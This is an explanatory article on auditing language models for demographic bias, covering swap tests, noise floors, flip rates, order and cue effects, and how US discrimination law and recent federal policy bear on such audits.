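Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. If a model favoured women in shortlisting but gave them lower salary estimates, an employer that used it for both tasks might interview more women and offer them less.

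Part of the salary gap came from the way the résumés described people. The work histories were identical, but the male versions used words like "technical" and the female versions words like "understanding". The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions in a test of 300 résumés and four models. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models when the models acted as a recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert.

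The main salary results are signed averages, so they don't show how many women's versions received the higher estimate. Keita and colleagues say that individual résumés can differ in either direction.

### Pain treatment

American doctors tend to undertreat pain in patients from racial minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models would do the same. The study ran 17 models in 24 configurations, because some models can answer with or without written reasoning. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers then compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man who had the same symptoms.

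None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the whole study. Six remained significant after a less strict correction within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients, if we count a higher pain rating or an offer of opioids as favourable. The pain ratings differed by less than 0.2 points. The largest difference in opioid offers was 10 percentage points, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning. All six appeared when the case stated the patient's race rather than implying it only through a name.

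The models differed far more from one another. On one set of cases, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the white man ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model. An average across models would be a poor guide to the treatment any one model recommends.

Young and Matthews report signed averages, flip rates, and how often each model changed its answer when given an identical case again. Changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same case did. Large biases in opposite directions are therefore unlikely to be cancelling out in the small averages, although the opioid results were less precise than the pain ratings. Smaller biases that cancel out could still go unnoticed, because Young and Matthews don't give separate counts of flips in each direction for every model.

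One model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did show some changes in both directions. When the case stated race and sex, its pain rating differed in 10.5% of pairs with different identities, compared with 8.3% of pairs that repeated the same case. No group's average rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.1 points. Young and Matthews interpret this as the model responding to identity without consistently favouring any group. The difference between the two rates is small, so this is weak evidence of bias in opposing directions.

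When names alone signalled identity, the same model's bias appeared to have a consistent direction, with pain rated slightly higher for all seven other groups than for white men. But nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for white men. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's and only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken the model's response to one name for a bias against white men.

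## Separating bias from noise in swap tests

Young and Matthews could tell that most of the changes in Gemma 3's pain ratings had little to do with identity because they had also given the model identical cases twice. The flip rate for such repeats, with no swap, is called the noise floor. Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate for swapped cases usually greatly underestimates the bias.

### The quadratic result

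Suppose a system accepts the man's version of a case with probability p and the woman's version with probability q, and each run is independent. The two decisions differ if the system accepts only the man's version or only the woman's:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the man's version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the woman's version with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

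p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The expected net difference is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q. A swap therefore changes the net difference by its full effect, but raises the flip rate above the average floor by only the square of that effect, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show. In the table, a negative net difference favours women.

| Chance for man's version | Chance for woman's version | Flip rate | Average floor | Excess, in points | Net difference, in points |
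|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 49% | 1 | −10 |
| 10% | 30% | 34% | 30% | 4 | −20 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 | −100 |

In the first row, an auditor needs about 400 swap pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point net difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting the 1-point excess to the same standard would take about 39,000 pairs and as many repeats. The flip rate measures a swap's effect well only when the system's decisions are nearly deterministic, as in the last row.

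The floor has to be measured by repeating both versions. If the auditor in the first row repeats only the man's version, the floor is 50%, the same as the flip rate, and the swap appears to have no effect. With chances of 60% and 70%, the flip rate (46%) is lower than the floor for the man's version (48%). So a flip rate at or below the floor for one version is not evidence that the swap has no effect.

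### Opposed effects and repeated runs

The net difference is much more sensitive than the flip rate when the swap has a similar effect in every case. Random flips cancel out in the net difference, but so do real effects in opposite directions. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated both situations, with 2,000 audits for each number of cases. The table shows how often McNemar's test found a significant lean.

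| Cases per audit | No effect | Up 10 points in every case | Up 10 in half, down 10 in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the uniform effect and almost never detected the opposed effects, although their flip rates were similar (12.2% and 11.7%). With no effect, the flip rate was 7.8%. Most of the increase was extra noise, because the shifts moved many decisions closer to a 50% chance of either outcome. The noise floor, averaged over the two versions, rose to 11.5% with the uniform effect and 11.1% with the opposed effects.

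To find opposed effects, the auditor can run both versions of each case several times. If the system favours men in some cases and women in others, the cases where it favours men in the first half of the runs should tend to be cases where it favours men in the second half too. If the flips are random, the first half won't predict the second. Estimating the effect in a single case takes many more runs, about 400 of each version for a 10-point difference. That is as many as it takes to find a 10-point effect shared across 400 different cases.

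Pooling similar cases takes far fewer runs than repeating each case. If the auditor decides in advance to separate engineering from nursing, random flips still cancel within each job type, but a preference for men in engineering no longer cancels a preference for women in nursing. Repeated runs are most useful when nobody knows which split to make. They show that the opposed effects are real, and the auditor can then look for what the affected cases have in common.

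To keep the runs comparable, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and recording the time of each run, since a company may update a hosted model under the same name.

### How large the floor is

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor for a simulated clinical agent that assesses a patient, orders tests, reads the results, prescribes and writes notes. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with the patient description unchanged, and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

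Few of the individual decisions had a floor close to that average. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution over controlled substances, a decision for which the researchers gave no criteria. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the noise came from the other 21. In an earlier test with only four cases, the floor was 13.6%.

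The floor also differed between models, from 2.5% for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reduced it to zero in three of the four models the researchers ran locally, but a hosted model, gpt-oss-20B, still changed 2.3% of its decisions. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor. However, if the employer or hospital relies on a single answer, the audit should do the same, because voting changes the system being tested.

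The researchers' small pilot shows how easily noise can look like bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which might seem worth reporting. Repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. (A wording error affected some of these comparisons, so even that floor is unreliable.)

A noise floor measured on one set of cases or models can mislead an auditor who applies it to another. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Changing names or other demographic details flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8%, and rephrasing the same fact, such as giving a death rate instead of a survival rate, flipped 5.0%. Among 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym,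 about 5% flipped.

The demographic flip rate was within this 5% baseline in all ten fields, with a maximum of 4.7%. Basu and Chakraborty infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. But noise affects name swaps as much as any other edit, so an average flip rate of 2.2% suggests that the true noise rate for those models and cases was well below 5%. Three of the models flipped in only 1.1% to 1.3% of pairs across all three kinds of change.

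The number of flips is also compatible with a substantial bias. An average of 2.2% over roughly 1,100 pairs is about 24 flips. If all 24 favoured white names, the net difference would be 2.2 points, which would be highly significant under McNemar's test and about the same as the racial gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. If they split 12 to 12, there would be no evidence of directional bias. Both results would be within the 5% baseline, so the direction of the flips is needed to tell them apart.

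### Comparing more than two groups

When an audit covers six groups, a natural summary of each case is the range between its highest and lowest scores. This range needs a larger noise floor than a comparison of two versions, because six random numbers usually spread more widely than two.

*AgentFairBench* shows that if scores vary randomly around the same average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by 1.13σ on average, and the range across six runs averages 2.53σ. The ratio is therefore about 2.25 even without bias. An early draft compared a six-group range with the difference between two runs and reported the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

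Decisions have the same problem if the auditor counts a flip whenever the six versions don't all agree. Suppose a system accepts 10% of applications at random. Two runs differ 18% of the time, but six runs don't all agree 47% of the time.

The remedy is to compare the range across six groups with the range across six repeats. The benchmark's researchers could calculate the ratio of the group range to the noise floor for 40 combinations of model, field and instructions. The ratio was above 1 for 32 combinations when the floor came from two runs, but for only 10 when it came from six. Those 10 came from models so consistent that the floor was close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable.

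Even with the right floor, a range doesn't show which groups gained, so the researchers also tested whether the groups' average scores differed consistently across cases. Four of the 34 tests were significant after correction. All four were in hiring, and none of those combinations had a range clearly above its floor. Two other combinations had ranges clearly above the floor but no consistent order among the groups, so neither the range nor the test of averages can replace the other.

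In all four significant results, white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The test shows only that the group labels matter, not that white men in particular are worse off. In a fifth result, just short of significance, Black men's names came last, 4.5 points below the highest group. The best evidence for a pattern is that white men came last in the pooled results for both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later. *AgentFairBench* gives the chance of that as 1 in 36, which applies if the group was named in advance. If the first set of profiles suggested the group, the relevant chance is 1 in 6, and the evidence is much weaker.

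With six groups, an auditor can keep the direction of differences by comparing five groups with a fixed reference group, which gives five signed differences, or by comparing every pair, which gives 15. The auditor can also report how far each group's score is above or below the six-group average for the same case. Those six numbers always add up to zero, so averaging them would be pointless.

For each of eight gender and ethnic groups, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the share of decisions against the group from the share in its favour, then averages the results. This average was smaller for most models when names replaced explicit labels such as race. The drop could reflect less bias, or preferences for some groups could be offsetting preferences against others, so the figures for each group would be more informative.

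### The order of the options

A system can be perfectly repeatable and still give answers that depend on an irrelevant detail of the question. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports a November 2026 audit of 1,638,000 decisions by models that return a choice from a list, usually with probabilities, instead of writing text.

One of its benchmarks, BBQ, describes two people or groups and asks a question such as which of them uses drugs. The options are the two groups and an answer like "can't answer". When the researchers swapped the first two options, the share of choices that changed ranged from 0.0% for a model called Von, in all 11 question categories, to 72.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model in its worst category. Rerunning the same questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of choices. An auditor who measured only this noise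 floor would conclude that the models were very stable.

Order matters most when a swap test presents two people together. If the man always comes first, a preference for the first option looks like a preference for men. Testing both orders and averaging removes that error, but the average can hide how much the model's answers depend on order. In another benchmark, researchers asked models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is 0.50, which looks like no preference. For gpt-oss-20B the two figures were 0.826 and 0.807, so order had almost no effect on its preference. Publishing the result for each order shows whether a model is responding to the content or to the order.

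### Rating people singly or side by side

An earlier study of charitable aid by Lukk suggested that the format of a question can reverse a bias. Models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time.

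The swap tests showed no reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons between a minority group and white applicants was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, about half the advantage in the charity study. The uncorrected 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero, so a small advantage remains plausible.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. The researchers therefore planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. A planted disparity of 0.50 produced an estimate of 0.48, but one of 0.10 produced an estimate of 0.08 with an interval that included zero (−0.07 to 0.22). They could reliably recover only disparities of 0.25 or above, which are larger than the effects in dispute. With more hiring data, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large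 as 0.067 places, the largest that the charity study had found for any group. The lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places. In standardised terms this was nearly twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data are also consistent with the two being equal. The paper concludes that verdicts reflect how an audit is constructed more than they reflect demographic bias. That seems right for average effects in these five models. But the 36 comparisons are signed averages, so opposite biases in different applications could have cancelled out.

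The study also shows that results from a subset of applications can be misleading. When the researchers reworded the instructions for some of the applications, the Black–white difference in ratings appeared to move by 0.32 points against Black applicants because the two groups' names were on different applications in that subset, and the ones with Black names were weaker. When the researchers compared the same applications, the change shrank to 0.01 points.

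### Names, dialects and explicit labels

Two audits can also disagree because they signal the same group in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of cue using 14.8 million prompts. The prompt gave the user's first name, stated their race and gender, included an earlier conversation with someone from the group, or used African American Vernacular English. Users asked three models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law.

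Across three tasks and three models, eight of the nine task-model combinations had at least two cues that gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others. The same was true for gender in eight combinations, where at least two cues gave differences in opposite directions.

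On average, a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues say that an audit with one cue would misstate the direction about that often. That claim is too strong because the majority of four rather different cues isn't necessarily right, and it is safer to conclude that there may be no single direction of bias.

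This is partly because some cues hardly convey race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from names, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. Changing a cue can also change other things about the prompt, such as its wording. Another model, OLMo2, never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet it showed the largest racial differences of the three models when dialect was the cue. It was presumably responding to the wording itself. Someone who writes in that dialect would still be disadvantaged, but it would be wrong to attribute this to the model's belief about their race.

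Explicit labels can distort results in a different way. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial adjectives into fixed sentences, such as a definition of a cartoonist, and asked models to classify the sentiment. Many models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups. The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility. American writers usually mention race only when a person isn't white, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, which may be causing the errors.

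This explanation is plausible but unproven. Testing it directly would require training a model on text that mentions everyone's race equally often. An easier check, which Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest, is to include a version of each sentence with no racial label. If adding "White" and adding "Black" both make the sentiment more negative, the difference between them is a poor measure of how the model treats either group.

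Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the result for each one. A pooled figure would let opposite results cancel, as opposite flips do. The cues that people use with the system deserve the most weight. For example, a lender whose forms include names but not race should give more weight to the effect of names.

### Distance from the cutoff

The size of a swap's effect on a probability or score doesn't determine how many decisions the swap flips. If a system recommends whichever of two patients has the higher probability, a move from 48% to 53% changes the recommendation, but a larger move from 20% to 45% doesn't.

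*Same Facts, Different Updates* shows this with four models that divide a probability between two patients. Patient A has an 85% chance of successful treatment, and patient B has a slightly lower chance. Each model answers, then is given one more fact, for example that B is a caregiver and A has no dependents. The added fact moved DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers the furthest on average but, as the section on cancellation explains, flipped only 19% of its choices. It moved GPT-5-mini's answers less but flipped 81% of its choices.

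The flip rate also depended on the cases. Flips were more common when B's chance of success was 82.5% than when it was 78.75%, because a smaller medical difference leaves the choice closer to even. An auditor can therefore raise or lower the flip rate without changing the model by choosing closer or clearer cases.

The study counts a flip only when B's probability rises above 50%, which helps explain why the flip rate for age was zero. Identifying B as an older adult generally moved the models towards A, and this measure doesn't count changes in that direction. Counting changes in both directions would be better, although B usually began as the less likely choice, so its probability had little room to fall.

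The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers asked the question. The caregiver fact raised the share of GPT-5-mini's recommendations for B by 81 percentage points when the model could see its earlier answer, and by 2.5 points when it considered each version afresh. A hospital that updates cases within one conversation would learn little from a swap test that submits each version separately.

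An option to abstain can hide a lean in a similar way. In the audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a commercial model called Jev chose "can't answer" for 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so its choices showed almost no bias. But its probabilities leaned towards the stereotype in all 11 categories. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 64% to "can't answer", 36% to the judge and 0% to the line cook. If a customer removed the option to abstain, the lean could start to affect decisions.

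Greedy decoding creates its own cutoff. Suppose a hospital's system samples its answers at random, and a swap raises the probability of a "yes" from 10% to 40%. Patients in the two groups will get different answers quite often, but an audit with greedy decoding will record "no" both before and after the swap. If the swap instead raises the probability from 49% to 51%, the same audit will record a flip every time, although patients would hardly notice the difference. The audit should use the real system's settings and cutoff. The signed change in score, when available, shows what might happen if the cutoff moved.

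### The cost of splitting the results

Counting flips separately by direction, job type, cue and order reveals effects that are lost in a pooled count, but leaves fewer flips in each count. The invented audit, with 60 flips in favour of men and 30 in favour of women, had a McNemar statistic of 10. If its 1,000 pairs are split equally among ten job types and the flips divide in the same proportion, each job type has 6 flips in favour of men and 3 in favour of women. The statistic for each job type is then 1, and chance alone would produce a larger value about a third of the time.

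The exact test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in a subgroup with fewer than six flips. Even if five flips all favour the same group, the p-value is 0.06.

More comparisons also require a stricter threshold. For 36 tests, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 36, which gives 0.0014. The split of 60 to 30 has a p-value of 0.0016, so it would no longer be significant. A subgroup would need at least 11 flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance. At a flip rate of 9%, that requires about 120 pairs per subgroup, and many more if some flips go the other way.

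The choice of which tests to count can also change the findings. *AgentFairBench* reports four significant results from a set of 34 tests. It also reports that there would have been six under the researchers' original plan, which would have counted some overlapping data twice, and three under a stricter correction.

Each subgroup also needs its own noise floor. The clinical agent's floor was eight times higher for one decision than for another, so a pooled floor would make some subgroups look biased and others look unbiased. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore choose in advance a few splits where there is some reason to expect opposite effects, and test enough pairs in each. The auditor should confirm any other pattern in the data on a new set of cases.

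## What the law asks auditors to measure

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, which correspond roughly to the two kinds of audit. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic but excludes more of one group, without a good enough reason. According to the National Law Review, comparing groups' outcomes is a statistical method, not a third kind of discrimination, so the same figures can be evidence in either kind of case.

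### Disparate treatment and swap tests

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the test for this kind of causation is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, which is nearly how a swap test works.

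*Bostock* also bears on opposed flips. The Court imagined an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine. This employer may treat men and women about equally as groups, but has discriminated against both people. By the same reasoning, favouring women's names in 80 decisions does not excuse favouring men's names in 80 others.

A swap test doesn't prove disparate treatment, though. Courts usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an employer buys a language model without knowing that it responds to names. A changed decision for one applicant may also be noise. A swap test can also miss disparate treatment, as when an employer deliberately uses postcodes to exclude a racial group and changing the names on applications doesn't change any decisions.

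### Disparate impact and group rates

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

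Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a difference between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
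3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Group rates matter mainly at the first step, and even there they don't show which practice caused the difference. The third step is easier to test with software than with human recruiters, because an auditor can run the same applicants through an altered version of the tool and see how the group rates and the quality of the people selected change.

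The two prohibitions can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex, so an employer can't improve a poor impact ratio by giving women a lower cutoff. A swap test would detect the lower cutoff, because women who scored between the two cutoffs would be accepted under their own names and rejected under men's.

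### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule compares every group with the group that has the highest rate, so it can also apply to a low rate for men, unlike the version Hardt and colleagues describe, which protects one named group.

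The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may be disregarded if it is based on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

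The rule's result also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. A tool that accepts 95% of men and 80% of women passes with an acceptance ratio of 0.84, but it rejects women four times as often as men.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The summary gives each category's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by that of the most selected category). The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it doesn't require a swap test. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in court.

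Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published ratios are probably not representative.

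Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They blamed the law's narrow definition of the tools it covers, uncertainty about who counts as an independent auditor, and the difficulty of getting data from employers and software companies.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

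The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. That makes samples larger, but differences that favor one group at some employers or in some jobs can cancel out differences that favor another group elsewhere.

### A good impact ratio with 280 flips

Suppose a warehouse and a care home use the same screening tool, and an auditor analyzes their applicants together. The men and women who apply for each job are equally qualified. The auditor also runs a swap test on all 2,000 applications, although the law doesn't require one.

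| | Warehouse | Care home | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 452 of 1,000 (45.2%) |
| Women accepted | 228 of 600 (38%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 428 of 1,000 (42.8%) |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.76 (women) | 0.76 (men) | 0.95 (women) |
| A-favoured pairs (man's name) | 156 | 8 | 164 |
| B-favoured pairs (woman's name) | 12 | 104 | 116 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 14% | 14% |

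The combined ratio of 0.95 is above four fifths, but measured separately, the warehouse fails because of its treatment of women and the care home because of its treatment of men. The federal guidelines call for employers to keep figures for each job, which would reveal both problems. But a similar mixture within a single job would show up only in the swap test.

Half of the swap pairs started from a man's application and half from a woman's. If names have the same effect on both sets of applications, 140 of the 280 flips represent people who lost an interview because of their name: 82 women who would have been accepted with a man's name and 58 men who would have been accepted with a woman's name. In the other 140 flips, the applicant's own name helped them. The 140 people who lost an interview may have a complaint about disparate treatment, even though the published ratio makes the tool look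 almost neutral.

The Supreme Court rejected a related defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In that case, 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this final result was a defence to the discrimination claim. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting one Black employee doesn't make up for excluding another with the test.

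### Majority-group plaintiffs

Title VII gives the 58 men in the example the same protection as the 82 women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Several federal appeals courts had required members of majority groups to provide extra evidence in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement and held that Title VII protects every individual equally.

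The ruling matters for audits of language models because several models favour women's or Black applicants' names. A company that checked only for harm to women and minorities could miss decisions that flip against men and white applicants, for which it is liable.

*Ames* concerned disparate treatment. Majority groups' right to bring disparate-impact claims has been more controversial, and some legal scholars have argued that they can't. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this "asymmetric view of Title VII", arguing that the reasoning in *Ames* applies to both kinds of claim. This reading is reasonable because the Court relied on the word "individual" and quoted *Griggs* with approval, but the Court didn't decide the point.

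### US federal policy since April 2025

*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 April 2025 and the Federal Register published, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review existing ones. It mainly argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

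Several agencies have since removed disparate impact from their rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so first, in December, with *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). The Education Department and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

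A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on consumer lending took effect on 21 July 2026. It ends the "effects test", the version of disparate impact that applied to credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its own regulations on such claims, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, but the Supreme Court recognised them under the Act itself in 2015. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August 2026.

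The biggest change for hiring audits came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, the guidelines allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

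On this view, an impact ratio of 0.7 would be weak evidence by itself. It would matter more if the employer had refused an equally effective tool with a higher ratio. Under the opinion, statistics can also support a claim of intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't mention swap tests, but a one-sided set of flips would fit its approach better than a gap in selection rates, because the paired applications list the same qualifications.

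The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts or repeal what Congress enacted in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because an employer that relies on it could still lose a private lawsuit. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, which comes under a different statute.

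The EEOC has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. A letter from Representative Bobby Scott cites a September 2025 press report that the agency would close workers' disparate impact charges. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* describes an enforcement plan that gives priority to disparate treatment. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this shift makes it harder for the agency to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers, a source of data for comparing groups.

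The four-fifths rule is close to losing its official status. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December, so the four-fifths rule remains in effect, but the EEOC has little intention of using it.

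### A Supreme Court case that neither measure fits

The Supreme Court is about to consider how group rates bear on claims of intentional discrimination. It agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (PRRAC, 2026). A group of parents in Maryland says the county designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to reduce the number of Asian American students.

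*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a middle school admissions policy that doesn't mention race. Students qualify for a lottery through a standardised test, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. Lower courts dismissed a challenge to the policy because Asian American students were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm.

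An auditor who changed the race on a student's application would find that the decision stayed the same, because the policy uses the student's school. An auditor who compared admission rates across groups would find no disadvantage for Asian American students either. To test the parents' complaint, the auditor would have to run the same applicants through the old and new policies. That comparison could show who lost places because of the change, but not why the county made it. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

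### State rules on automated decisions

State laws have become more important as federal agencies withdraw. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, cover disparate treatment and disparate impact. Courts there can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025.

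None of these states requires one particular measure for every audit. California's approach gives employers a reason to use both directional bias measures and parity measures, since a good impact ratio would do little to rebut a claim of disparate treatment. State protection may not last, because the 2025 executive order directs the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

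### Discrimination law and the AI Act in the EU

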